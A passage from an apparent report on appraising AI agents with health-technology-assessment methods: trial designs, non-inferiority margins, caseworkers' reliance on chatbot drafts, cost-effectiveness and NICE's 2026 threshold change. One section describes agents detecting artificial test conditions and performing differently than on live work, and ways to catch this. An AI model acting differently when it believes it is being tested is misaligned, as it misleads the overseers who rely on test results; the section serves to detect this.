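Clinicians in the Kenyan trial saw about 90 patients each, and the researchers assumed that clustering would reduce the effective sample size by a factor of 1.5. With 10,000 claims in each office and a correlation of only 0.01 between claims in the same office, the factor would be about 101, so 30,000 claims from the department's three offices would be worth about 300 independent ones. The same number of claims from 30 offices would be worth about 2,700. Three offices are too few in any case, since one of the two groups would have only one office.

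An employer that plans to introduce an agent in every office, but can't do so all at once, can randomise the order in which offices start, which is called a staggered rollout or stepped-wedge trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one at four stroke centres, where software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the medical team. Among 243 patients, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the software, but the researchers had not designed the trial to show whether patients recovered better.

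In a staggered rollout, most of the work with the agent happens in the later months, so anything else that improves over time can look like an effect of the agent. Analysts reduce this problem by comparing, within each month, offices that have started using the agent with offices that haven't. Unless the department stops updating the agent during the trial, the first office might start with version 1 and the last with version 4, and the trial will measure a mixture of versions.

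### Comparing two agents through a shared comparator

Suppose one trial compares agent A with the office as it runs now, another trial does the same for agent B, and nobody has compared A with B. HTA bodies often face this problem with drugs, because companies seldom test their products against a rival's. They use an indirect comparison. If $d_{AC}$ is the effect of A relative to the shared comparator C, and $d_{BC}$ is the effect of B, then

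$$d_{AB} = d_{AC} - d_{BC}, \qquad SE_{AB} = \sqrt{SE_{AC}^2 + SE_{BC}^2}$$

where $SE$ is the standard error, a measure of each estimate's uncertainty. Suppose A reduces wrong awards by 4 percentage points and B by 2.5, each with a standard error of 1 point. A then appears 1.5 points better, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 points worse to 4.3 points better. Two trials that each gave a clear answer leave the department unable to say which agent to buy.

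The method also assumes that C is the same in both trials. This is reasonable for a placebo, but "the office as it runs now" could mean a well-staffed office with good software in one trial and a struggling one in the other. If the trials took place six months apart, officers in the later one may also have had better chatbots. An appraisal body should therefore treat an indirect comparison of agents as a stopgap until somebody can test them side by side.

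### Showing that an agent is no worse

An agent that does the work faster or more cheaply may be worth having even if it doesn't make fewer mistakes, provided claimants are no worse off. A non-inferiority trial tests whether that condition holds. Before the trial starts, the researchers set a margin $M$, the largest increase in the error rate they would accept in return for the other benefits. If $d$ is the error rate with the agent minus the error rate without it, the trial shows non-inferiority when the upper end of the confidence interval for $d$ is below $M$. It shows equivalence when the whole interval lies between $-M$ and $M$.

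If the two groups' confidence intervals overlap in a small trial, that doesn't show that the agent is as good as the officers, although people often conclude that it does. These invented results, with a margin of 2 percentage points, show why.

| Claims per group | Wrong without the agent (95% interval) | Wrong with the agent (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
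| 400 | 10.0% (7.1 to 12.9) | 13.0% (9.7 to 16.3) | 3.0 (−1.4 to 7.4) | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 10.0% (8.1 to 11.9) | 13.0% (10.9 to 15.1) | 3.0 (0.2 to 5.8) | Worse |
| 10,000 | 10.0% (9.4 to 10.6) | 10.5% (9.9 to 11.1) | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.3) | Non-inferior |
| 100,000 | 10.0% (9.8 to 10.2) | 10.5% (10.3 to 10.7) | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.8) | Slightly worse, but non-inferior |

With 400 claims per group, the two intervals overlap substantially, yet the agent could be adding more than 7 mistakes per 100 claims, or 7,400 more wrong awards a year in a department that handles 100,000 claims. With 1,000 claims per group, the intervals still overlap, although the agent is significantly worse. With 100,000 claims per group, the agent is clearly a little worse, but by less than the department said it would tolerate.

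The best example of a non-inferiority trial of medical AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either this way or with software that decided whether one or two radiologists should read them and helped the radiologists find cancers. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, which can rise because doctors detect cancers that would never have caused harm.

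The margin was a 20 per cent increase in the rate of interval cancers. ecancer reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with the software and 93 among 52,872 screened without it. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is just below 1.20, the new procedure was non-inferior. With a margin of 15 per cent, the same result would have been inconclusive. The trial also doesn't show that the software prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

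A result of "no worse" was valuable because the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, as Sánchez reports. Screening with the software also found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not raise the rate of false alarms. None of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

A generous non-inferiority margin can hide a difference that matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared a different system with radiologists on 115,973 cases, with a margin of 5 per cent. The system was non-inferior on specificity, its ability to clear healthy women, but it would have recalled 6.5 per cent of women for further tests, compared with 5.5 per cent for the first radiologist. It also found more cancers, 9.3 per 1,000 women instead of 7.5. About eight of the ten extra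 women recalled in every 1,000 would therefore have had a false alarm. Women and screening services might well accept that, but they should know about it when they set the margin.

Poor trials make it easier to show non-inferiority, meaning that the agent is no worse than the alternative, because contamination and staff who ignore the agent both make the two groups more alike. The same problems make it harder to show an improvement. When the Kenyan assistant raised its most serious kind of alert, experts judged over 90 per cent of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. An appraisal body should ask how often officers used the agent's drafts and see a separate analysis of the claims where they did.

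Agweyu and colleagues had set no margin for harm, and they warn that their result does not prove the assistant was equally safe. They estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. An office that wanted to rule out a small rise in wrongful evictions would face a similar problem.

Small losses can also build up from one version to the next. If the department accepted each new version as long as it was no more than 2 points worse than the last, five updates could add 10 points to the error rate without any of them failing. The department can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the original comparator.

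### Tasks and people that trials leave out

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

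METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some of them. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. The trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because the missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most.

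METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that everyone must do, and randomising developers instead of tasks. It expects that randomising developers would make recruitment even harder. A benefits department is better placed because its officers don't choose which claims arrive. If the department randomises claims on arrival, and analysts keep every claim in its assigned group, nobody can withhold the difficult ones. Officers who have grown used to an agent could still resist the trial, which is a good reason to run it before the agent is widely used.

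An agent can also look better than it is if it is tested only on selected work. Alibaba's agent received only standard questions, which were under a tenth of the total, and workers still had to take over in 65 per cent of the chats it started. Its results are weak evidence of how it would have handled the rest. An appraisal body should ask what share of all the work the trial covered and who selected that work.

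### What officers do with good and bad drafts

The benefits agent only drafts decisions, so a trial has to measure what officers do with the drafts. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles claim food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked alone averaged 49 per cent, while the 94 who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot averaged 70 per cent.

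The researchers wrote the suggestions beforehand, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it cut their accuracy from 38 per cent to about 19. The correlation between a chatbot's actual and perceived accuracy was 0.04, so caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. They also ignored many correct suggestions, and scored only 76 per cent with chatbots that were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

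With this design, the department could run one trial to find out how officers' accuracy depends on the agent's, and then measure only the agent whenever a new version came out. In Los Angeles, caseworkers scored 73 per cent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, only three points less than with the best ones. A more accurate version would therefore have helped little unless caseworkers also learned to trust it. However, the relationship might not hold for a version that made different kinds of mistakes, especially mistakes that officers found harder to spot.

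An hour of test questions also can't show how people's behaviour changes over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot with caseworkers in Los Angeles. Officers might instead get better with practice, in which case an early trial would understate the agent's value.

Officers who use the agent might also get worse at working alone. Sánchez cites a Polish study in which specialists found growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall, but it suggests a risk for trials in which the same staff alternate between working with and without an agent. If their unaided work deteriorates, the agent will look better by comparison. Some officers should therefore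 work without the agent for the whole trial.

### When an agent can tell it is in a test

AI agents may show something like the Hawthorne effect. A model can detect signs that a task is artificial, such as invented names or an unusually tidy file, and may then behave differently. In one of Anthropic's security exercises, the model's reasoning treated a real system as part of a simulation. A benefits agent might open the tax record for 99 per cent of test claims but only 90 per cent of live ones, so its test score would overstate its performance on live claims.

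The department can check for this by slipping copies of old claims, with the names and dates changed, into the live queue. It can also audit a random sample of live claims after the agent has finished with them. If the agent does clearly worse on live claims than in the formal test, the committee should rely on the live results.

### Trials that keep up with new versions

Evidence from even well-run trials goes out of date. The Alibaba experiment ended in August 2024, but the paper is dated May 2026. The Kenyan trial used a model from May 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results came out in June 2026.

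Agents can change a lot in a year. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A trial is still needed, because an office would have its own procedures and staff to check the work.

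In medicine, a platform trial tests a stream of new treatments against a shared comparison group that continues throughout the trial. Researchers add treatments as the trial runs and drop those that fail. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the RECOVERY trial in British hospitals took about three months to show that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths and that hydroxychloroquine didn't help.

The benefits department could run something similar. Most claims would go to the approved version of the agent, some to a candidate version and some to officers without an agent. If the candidate did well, it would become the approved version, and testing would begin on the next candidate. Analysts would compare each version's results only with results for claims that arrived in the same weeks, since rules and officers' habits change. They would also need to set the number of interim checks in advance,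 because even a harmless version will fail one by chance if it is checked enough times.

Finding enough claims would be easy. If both groups have the same error rate $p$, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{M^2}$$

claims in each group. With an error rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 2 points, that is about 3,500 claims per group, and the department receives enough for two groups in less than a month. Finding the mistakes is harder. If an auditor needs 40 minutes to decide a claim afresh, checking all 7,000 would take about 4,700 hours, or roughly three people for a year. Some outcomes are also slow to appear, so the department would have to keep following claims through to appeal after the version that handled them had gone.

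Companies already run short randomised comparisons when they launch a product. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI assistant that Alibaba ran with 5,940 new customer service workers, in addition to the 17-day trial of its agent. Alibaba gave everyone the tool the day after each trial ended, which left little time to study the results and no comparison group for effects that emerged later. A public service could instead keep a small group of officers working without the agent after its trial.

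### Running two versions on the same claim

Agents are much easier to test than drugs in one respect, because the department can run two versions of an agent on the same claim, while a patient who has taken one drug can't go back and take the other instead. The department can also run one version ten times to see how much its answers vary, or change only the claimant's name to see whether the award changes. Nobody is at risk if the drafts go to the researchers instead of the officers.

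Using the same claims for both versions also removes the luck of which group gets the harder ones. The number of claims needed then depends on $q$, the share of claims that exactly one of the two versions gets right:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times q}{M^2}$$

If each version makes mistakes on 10 per cent of claims, but only 4 per cent of claims are ones that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, the department needs about 780 claims instead of 7,000. Auditors only have to check the claims where the two versions calculate different awards, because when the awards match, any mistake counts equally against both. There might be about 40 claims with different awards, and an auditor could decide them in under 30 hours. The department would still need a wider audit from time to time to find mistakes that both versions make.

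Officers can't repeat a claim in this way because they would remember it. The Colorado trial used the next best method and gave the same claim to different people.

Old claims also can't show how claimants would have responded to a different agent. If the new version asks for a tenancy agreement more clearly, more people may send the right document the first time, but the file contains only what they sent in reply to the old letter. The department can use old claims to reject a version that calculates awards badly, but it needs a live trial to find out whether claimants get paid sooner.

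## Judging value for money

The department can use trials to measure how many more or fewer claims an agent gets right than officers do, but it must judge separately whether the difference is worth the money. The answer may not be obvious, because an agent could easily turn out cheaper than officers but slightly less accurate. HTA bodies handle such trade-offs by comparing the difference in cost with the difference in effect.

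### The ratio and the net benefit

The usual measure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

$$\text{ICER} = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{E_1 - E_0}$$

Here $C_1$ and $E_1$ are the intervention's cost and effect, and $C_0$ and $E_0$ are the comparator's. If a new drug costs £16,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds half a QALY, its ICER is £32,000 per QALY. The payer compares this with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the most it will normally spend for one extra unit of effect.

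Net benefit uses the same figures in another form:

$$\text{NB} = \lambda (E_1 - E_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold. If the threshold is £35,000 per QALY, the drug has a net benefit of £1,500 per patient and is worth adopting. If it is £30,000, the net benefit is minus £1,000.

In an invented example for the benefits department, officers decide 100,000 claims a year at £12 each and get 94 per cent right. With the agent, each claim costs £5, and the department also spends £400,000 a year on assurance, the work of checking that the agent still performs as it should. The total comes to £9 a claim, and 93 per cent of decisions are right. The department therefore saves £300,000 a year and loses 1,000 correct decisions, or £300 saved for each correct decision lost. The net benefit in pounds is

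$$\text{NB} = 300{,}000 - 1{,}000\lambda$$

so the agent is worth adopting only if the department values a correct decision at less than £300.

The ICER is easy to misread here because an agent that costs less and works worse is a good buy if its ICER is high, the reverse of the rule for a drug that costs more and works better. Negative ratios are even more confusing. If only 50,000 claims arrive, the agent costs £13 a claim, which is £50,000 more in total than the officers, and gets 500 fewer right, so its ICER is minus £100. An agent that saved £50,000 and got 500 more right would have the same ICER, although it would be better on both counts. Net benefit distinguishes the two, so it is the safer measure for agents.

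The £300 saved per correct decision lost is also uncertain. If a trial with 10,000 claims in each group found this difference of one percentage point, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The agent would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, but the saving could be from about £180 to £950 per correct decision lost.

### Costs that change after the appraisal

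An agent's cost is less fixed than a pill's. Hill and colleagues point out that suppliers of frontier AI often charge by subscription, by user or by the amount of use, so the bill can grow as staff use a system more or find new tasks for it. An update that made the benefits agent read each document twice could raise the department's bill even if the listed price stayed the same.

Suppose £3 of the £5 per claim pays for officers' time and £2 for the agent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

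| Assumption | Cost per claim with the agent | Yearly saving | Saving per correct decision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | £9 | £300,000 | £300 |
| Agent's fee halves to £1 | £8 | £400,000 | £400 |
| Agent's fee doubles to £4 | £11 | £100,000 | £100 |
| Assurance costs £600,000 | £11 | £100,000 | £100 |
| A third of the freed staff time produces nothing | £12 | None | None |
| Only 50,000 claims arrive | £13 | £50,000 loss | None |

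The staff-time assumption deserves the most suspicion. The agent frees officers' time worth £9 per claim, or £900,000 a year. But if a third of that time neither reduces the pay bill nor goes to useful work, the department still pays £300,000 for it, which cancels the whole net saving.

The cost of assurance is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear on the supplier's invoice. Hill and colleagues list its recurring costs as monitoring, audits, incident response, cybersecurity, update validation and staff retraining. They liken these to the follow-up appointments and tests that HTA already counts for long-term treatments. Much of the cost may stay the same however many claims arrive, which puts small offices at a disadvantage. In the example, the agent saves money only if the department handles more than about 57,000 claims a year.

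The agent may also increase the number of claims, an example of what Hill and colleagues call induced demand. Suppose easier claiming raises the number from 100,000 to 120,000. The department would still spend £200,000 less than before and make 17,600 more correct decisions in total. The agent would appear better on both counts, although each claimant would be more likely to get a wrong decision. If the new claimants are families who used to give up on the form, the increase is a real benefit. If most of them have no chance of an award, the department is mainly producing correct refusals, which are worth much less.

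Hill and colleagues want economic analyses to show how costs and effects could change with updates, patterns of use and the work of oversight, but they don't ask NICE to predict future prices. NICE already does something similar for immunotherapies, where analysts commonly assume that the benefit wanes over time. For an agent, it would help to publish the values at which the conclusion changes. In the example, the saving disappears if the agent's fee rises above £5 a claim or assurance costs more than £700,000 a year. The department could monitor both figures and start a review if either passes its threshold.

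### Cost per correct result

AI researchers have a simpler measure of value. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt, $C$, by the probability that it succeeds, $R$:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

If each attempt by a model costs 10p and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs 40p on average. This cost can then be compared across the available models and a human expert, who is assumed to be right nearly every time, to find the cheapest source of a correct answer to each problem.

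"Cost-of-Pass: An Economic Framework for Evaluating Language Models" reports that the cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The models tested are now old, but at that rate the costs in an appraisal could quickly go out of date. The cheapest model to use depended on the task. For adding two-digit numbers, a small Llama model cost about a four-hundredth as much as OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, a correct answer would have cost about $15 for someone who could use only that Llama model or a human expert, compared with $2 for someone who could use OpenAI's o3-mini or the expert. So an appraisal body can't assume that either the cheapest model or the strongest one is the best value.

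Cost per correct decision works well as a measure when somebody can easily recognise a failure and try again, as a programmer can by running tests on the agent's code. It works badly for benefit claims because a wrong decision often looks like a right one. Officers cost £12.77 per correct decision (£12 divided by 0.94) and the agent costs £9.68, so the agent looks 24 per cent cheaper, however much harm its mistakes do. A system that charged £1 a claim and got half of them wrong would look better than either, at £2 per correct decision.

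The remedy is to include the cost of a mistake, $L$. The expected cost of a claim is then

$$C + (1-R)L$$

The agent is cheaper when $9 + 0.07L$ is less than $12 + 0.06L$, that is, when a mistake costs less than £300. Calculating net benefit gives the same threshold.

### What evaluations of medical AI have found

Most published economic evaluations of medical AI are favourable. NICE reviewed 21 of them, from April 2021 to June 2022, as part of an EU research project. Thirteen found the AI cost-effective, or both cheaper and more effective than the comparator. Only one clearly found that it was not cost-effective.

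The reviewers judged that six of the evaluations had very serious limitations and another 11 had potentially serious ones. The AI's developer had funded four of the worst six. One of these four, on screening for an irregular heartbeat, left out the cost of introducing the software and assumed that everyone it flagged would have the follow-up test. Another of the six, on lung cancer scans, found that the software saved money and improved health, but this changed to "not cost-effective" when the analysts varied the software's accuracy and price.

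Conflicts of interest probably don't explain all the favourable results, since three of the four evaluations with only minor limitations were also favourable. The fourth, based on a trial in Malawi of software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, was the one that found the AI not cost-effective. Four studies are too few for a general conclusion, though, and none of the 21 concerned an agent carrying out long tasks.

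In response to these problems, NICE developed CHEERS-AI, a reporting checklist for economic evaluations of AI. It keeps the 28 items of an existing standard, adds eight AI-related details, and includes ten new items on matters such as users' autonomy and whether the AI learns over time. An evaluation of the benefits agent might follow it by stating how freely officers can depart from the agent's draft and whether the agent changes with use. Readers could then see what the analysts had assumed, but the assumptions could still be wrong. For example, an analyst could complete every item and still count each minute of freed time as money saved. The department would also need an independent group to rerun the analysis, as NICE's academic reviewers do.

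### What a threshold stands for

Even with a perfect estimate of costs, the department would still need to set a value for a correct decision. Health economists have two ways of doing this.

One way to judge value for money is to ask what society would pay for a health gain. If people would pay £50,000 for an extra year of life in full health (one quality-adjusted life year, or QALY), a treatment that provides one for £40,000 seems a good buy. Another way is to ask what the money would otherwise have achieved. If the NHS must fund the treatment by cutting care that would have produced three QALYs for the same £40,000, patients gain one QALY but lose three. How much people would pay for a QALY doesn't change that loss. If they would pay far more than the NHS spends to produce one, that is a reason to increase the NHS's budget, but not to spend its existing budget on less productive treatments.

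*Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) bases the threshold on the health lost when new spending displaces existing care. Claxton and colleagues compared local areas of the NHS that spent different amounts. They estimated how a change in an area's total budget altered its spending on each of 23 kinds of care, such as cancer or heart disease, and how that spending affected deaths. They then converted the results into QALYs. Based on 2008 spending, their central estimate was that the NHS lost one QALY for every £12,936 taken from existing care.

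The calculation needs assumptions wherever data are missing, especially on how spending affects quality of life. Barnsley, Karlsberg-Schaffer and Sussex, in *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81*, called the calculation an excellent attempt at a difficult question but opposed using its result as NICE's threshold. The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2015) explained that a shortage of data had made the researchers rely on many strong assumptions. Later estimates from the same research group run from about £6,000 to £13,000 per QALY, and the health department uses £15,000 in its own impact assessments. The exact figure is open to dispute, but all of these are well below the £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE used until this year.

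According to Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, that range came from judgement in NICE's early years, when nobody had good estimates of what new treatments displaced. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes how committees used to apply it. A drug's ICER was supposed to be below £20,000 for routine use. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered matters such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 the drug did not count as cost-effective. There were exceptions, and NICE still uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments for ultra-rare diseases.

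### Why NICE's threshold rose in 2026

In April 2026 the standard range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The drug with an ICER of £32,000 would have been too expensive under the old range, but a committee could now recommend it. At the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, the £16,000 spent per patient would have produced about 1.07 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, more than twice the 0.5 QALYs the drug adds.

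The threshold increase was part of a trade deal. The United States agreed to charge no tariff on British medicines for at least three years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). In return, the UK agreed to pay more for medicines. Besides raising the threshold, it promised to increase spending on new medicines from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of GDP over ten years, and it cut the rebate that companies pay to the NHS.

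To carry out the deal, ministers gave themselves the power to direct NICE on its threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to the proposal. Many respondents feared political interference, and 76 per cent opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on method changes that follow from such a direction. The government went ahead with both measures. It argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. It also argued that NICE would keep control of its other methods.

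OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* gives some support to this view. Elected ministers arguably should set the threshold, since it should reflect public priorities, which may include economic growth as well as health. But OHE also wants a regular, evidence-based process for future changes, and asks whether the new numbers were based on any evidence.

NICE (2025) expected the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommended about 70 a year, or 91 per cent of those it evaluated. Critics conclude that the NHS will mostly pay more for drugs it would have bought anyway. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues add that if the threshold no longer reflects displaced health, NICE's careful estimates of costs and effects could become "performative rather than informative".

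*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) estimates that the whole deal will cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths, unless the NHS gets extra money to pay for it. These figures include the promised rise in spending and the smaller rebate, so they don't measure the effect of the threshold alone. The government disputed earlier calculations by Claxton's team. A spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would widen access to medicines "without taking essential funding from our frontline NHS services".

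A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, applies the same method to recent pay rises for resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. Pay rises also use money that could have bought other care, so the method may be roughly right in both cases, even though the comparison is meant to make the original figure look absurd. The reply is more convincing about what Cross and colleagues leave out. They give no value to the health the extra medicines will produce, the fall in drug prices once patents expire, or any benefit outside the health system. NICE's approval rate also excludes drugs that companies never submit because the price would be too low. The death estimate is therefore a gross figure, and the net effect could be considerably smaller.

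The government has not published enough for either side to settle the matter. Both sides want it to release its impact assessment, and in September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine the deal's value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). The drug industry's trade body has since estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate leaves out patients who lose other care.

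A threshold for AI agents would probably come under similar pressure, since governments want AI companies to invest in their countries. If ministers wanted to pay more for an agent because its developer had promised to build a data centre, they could record that as a separate reason. Raising the official value of a correct housing decision instead would hide that reason and change how every other agent is judged.

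### A threshold without a health budget

The displacement method needs a fixed budget and a common unit of benefit. The NHS roughly has both, but even there the threshold isn't the same for all products. NICE says the 2026 threshold increase applies only to products that go through a technology appraisal, which excludes digital products it evaluates by other routes. If a drug and a piece of software are funded from the same budget, it is hard to justify paying more for a QALY from the drug.

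Governments pay for AI agents out of many budgets, so money saved in one department may never reach another. The agents' results also have no common unit, so a single national cost threshold per unit of effect would have no clear meaning.

Within one department, the displacement method can still work. Suppose officers could find and correct wrong decisions by rechecking claims, at a cost of £150 for each decision corrected. The department could adopt the agent, save £300,000, and spend £150,000 of that on correcting 1,000 decisions. It would then have the same accuracy as before and £150,000 left over. If each correction cost £400, correcting those decisions would cost £400,000, which is more than the saving, and the department should keep its present system. The department can therefore use the cost of producing a correct decision in some other way as its threshold.

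This works only if the department spends the money on rechecking and the corrected mistakes are as serious as the new ones. Correcting 1,000 awards that were a few pounds out does not make up for 200 wrongful refusals. Each correction may also cost more once officers have found the easy mistakes.

A private employer has even less need of a fixed budget. If an agent brings in more than it costs, the employer can borrow to pay for it without giving up anything else. The most the employer would pay is what the result is worth to it, and that value may leave out harm to customers and outsiders.

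### Cost–benefit analysis

Governments already have a method for decisions that cross budgets. Cost–benefit analysis puts a money value on every important effect, on everyone affected, and adds the values together. Road planners use it to compare construction costs with shorter journeys and fewer deaths. If $B_{it}$ and $C_{it}$ are the benefits and costs to group $i$ in year $t$, the total is

$$\sum_t \sum_i \frac{w_i (B_{it} - C_{it})}{(1+r)^t}$$

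where $r$ is a discount rate that gives later effects less weight, and $w_i$ is the weight on each group. A project is worthwhile if the total is positive. For an agent that the department expects to replace within a year or two, discounting hardly matters, but the weights and money values may decide the result.

The table continues the example with 100,000 claims, one year and equal weights. It assumes that the agent also gets people paid sooner, and that a fifth of the extra mistakes are wrongful refusals.

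| Effect of the agent | Value |
|---|---|
| Department's saving | +£300,000 |
| 100,000 claimants get a decision a week sooner, at £2 each | +£200,000 |
| 800 more awards with small errors, at £100 each | −£80,000 |
| 200 more wrongful refusals, at £2,500 each | −£500,000 |
| Total | −£80,000 |

The agent saves the department money but leaves people worse off overall. This result depends on the cost assigned to a wrongful refusal, and the agent would be worth adopting if that cost were below £2,100. The department should publish this threshold so that readers who would assign a different cost can see whether it changes the decision.

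The cost of a refusal in this table is the hardship it causes and the work of correcting it. It excludes the unpaid award, which economists call a transfer because the department keeps the money that the family loses. If an agent wrongly refused thousands of families, an analysis of the department's budget alone would count the unpaid awards as a saving. In a full cost–benefit analysis with equal weights, the department's gain and the families' loss would cancel out. If the analysis gave more weight to a pound lost by a poor family, the unpaid awards would count as a net loss.

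The most difficult step is putting a monetary value on hardship. Analysts can ask people what they would pay to avoid a wrongful refusal, but most housing claimants have little money and so can offer little. Their answers would therefore undervalue the harm to the people it affects most. Weighting the answers can correct for this, but someone has to choose the weights. There is also a moral objection to letting enough saved time outweigh a fair hearing. The department could respect that objection by setting a minimum standard for appeals and explanations and using cost–benefit analysis only to choose among systems that meet it.

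Counting everything in money doesn't remove the limit on spending. If the department has £1 million for improvements and finds £5 million of proposals whose benefits exceed their costs, it has to turn most of them down. It would do best to rank them by benefit per pound and work down the list until the money ran out. The benefit per pound of the last proposal funded would then be the threshold that any new agent had to beat.

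## Recommending, requiring or refusing use, and who decides

Even a clearly positive net benefit doesn't oblige anyone to act. The appraisal body has to turn its findings into a verdict, and the law or an employer has to determine who must act on it.

NICE can recommend a drug for everyone its licence covers, or only for a narrower group. It can also allow the drug for a limited period while researchers collect evidence, confine it to research, or decline to recommend it. If NICE declines, a hospital may still buy the drug, but it has to find the money itself and rarely does.

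### What a recommendation obliges the NHS to do

When NICE recommends a treatment in a technology appraisal, the NHS in England has to fund it, usually within three months. Ministers set this duty in regulations. It also applies automatically to any device or diagnostic that NICE recommends in this way, as the government confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Under the NHS Constitution, patients then have a right to the treatment if their doctor thinks it suits them.

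Most of NICE's guidance on devices and software has less force. NICE expects healthcare professionals to take its guidance "fully into account", but the guidance does not override their individual responsibility, according to a notice at the front of *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023). Hardian Health, a consultancy for makers of digital health products, explains in *NICE’s evolving HealthTech approach* that hospital trusts and local health boards mostly decide for themselves whether to adopt such products.

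NHS England created something in between, the MedTech Funding Mandate, for selected products that are effective and save money. NHS England notes that the parties to the NHS's standard contract agree to comply with the mandate where it applies. Health Innovation East Midlands, which helps local services adopt new products, contrasts this with the older contractual duty only to have regard to NICE's guidance. A hospital may still depart from the mandate if it doesn't offer the service or if another treatment suits the patient better.

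| Route | What it obliges the NHS to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology appraisal | Fund the product | AI tools for prostate and breast biopsies, if NICE recommends them |
| MedTech Funding Mandate | Comply under contract, where relevant | HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow from heart scans |
| HealthTech guidance for routine use | Take the guidance into account | CaRi-Heart, which estimates the risk of dying from heart disease |
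| HealthTech guidance for early use | Nothing, but services may use the product on conditions while evidence accumulates | DERM, the skin-cancer software |

### The first AI tools in the funded route

Before 2026, NICE had put a few devices through technology appraisal, including the hybrid closed loop system for type 1 diabetes, in which software reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump by itself. NICE credits its guidance with raising uptake among children and young people from 36 to 73 per cent. Uptake might have risen anyway, and about a quarter of that group still don't use the system, even though the NHS has to pay for it.

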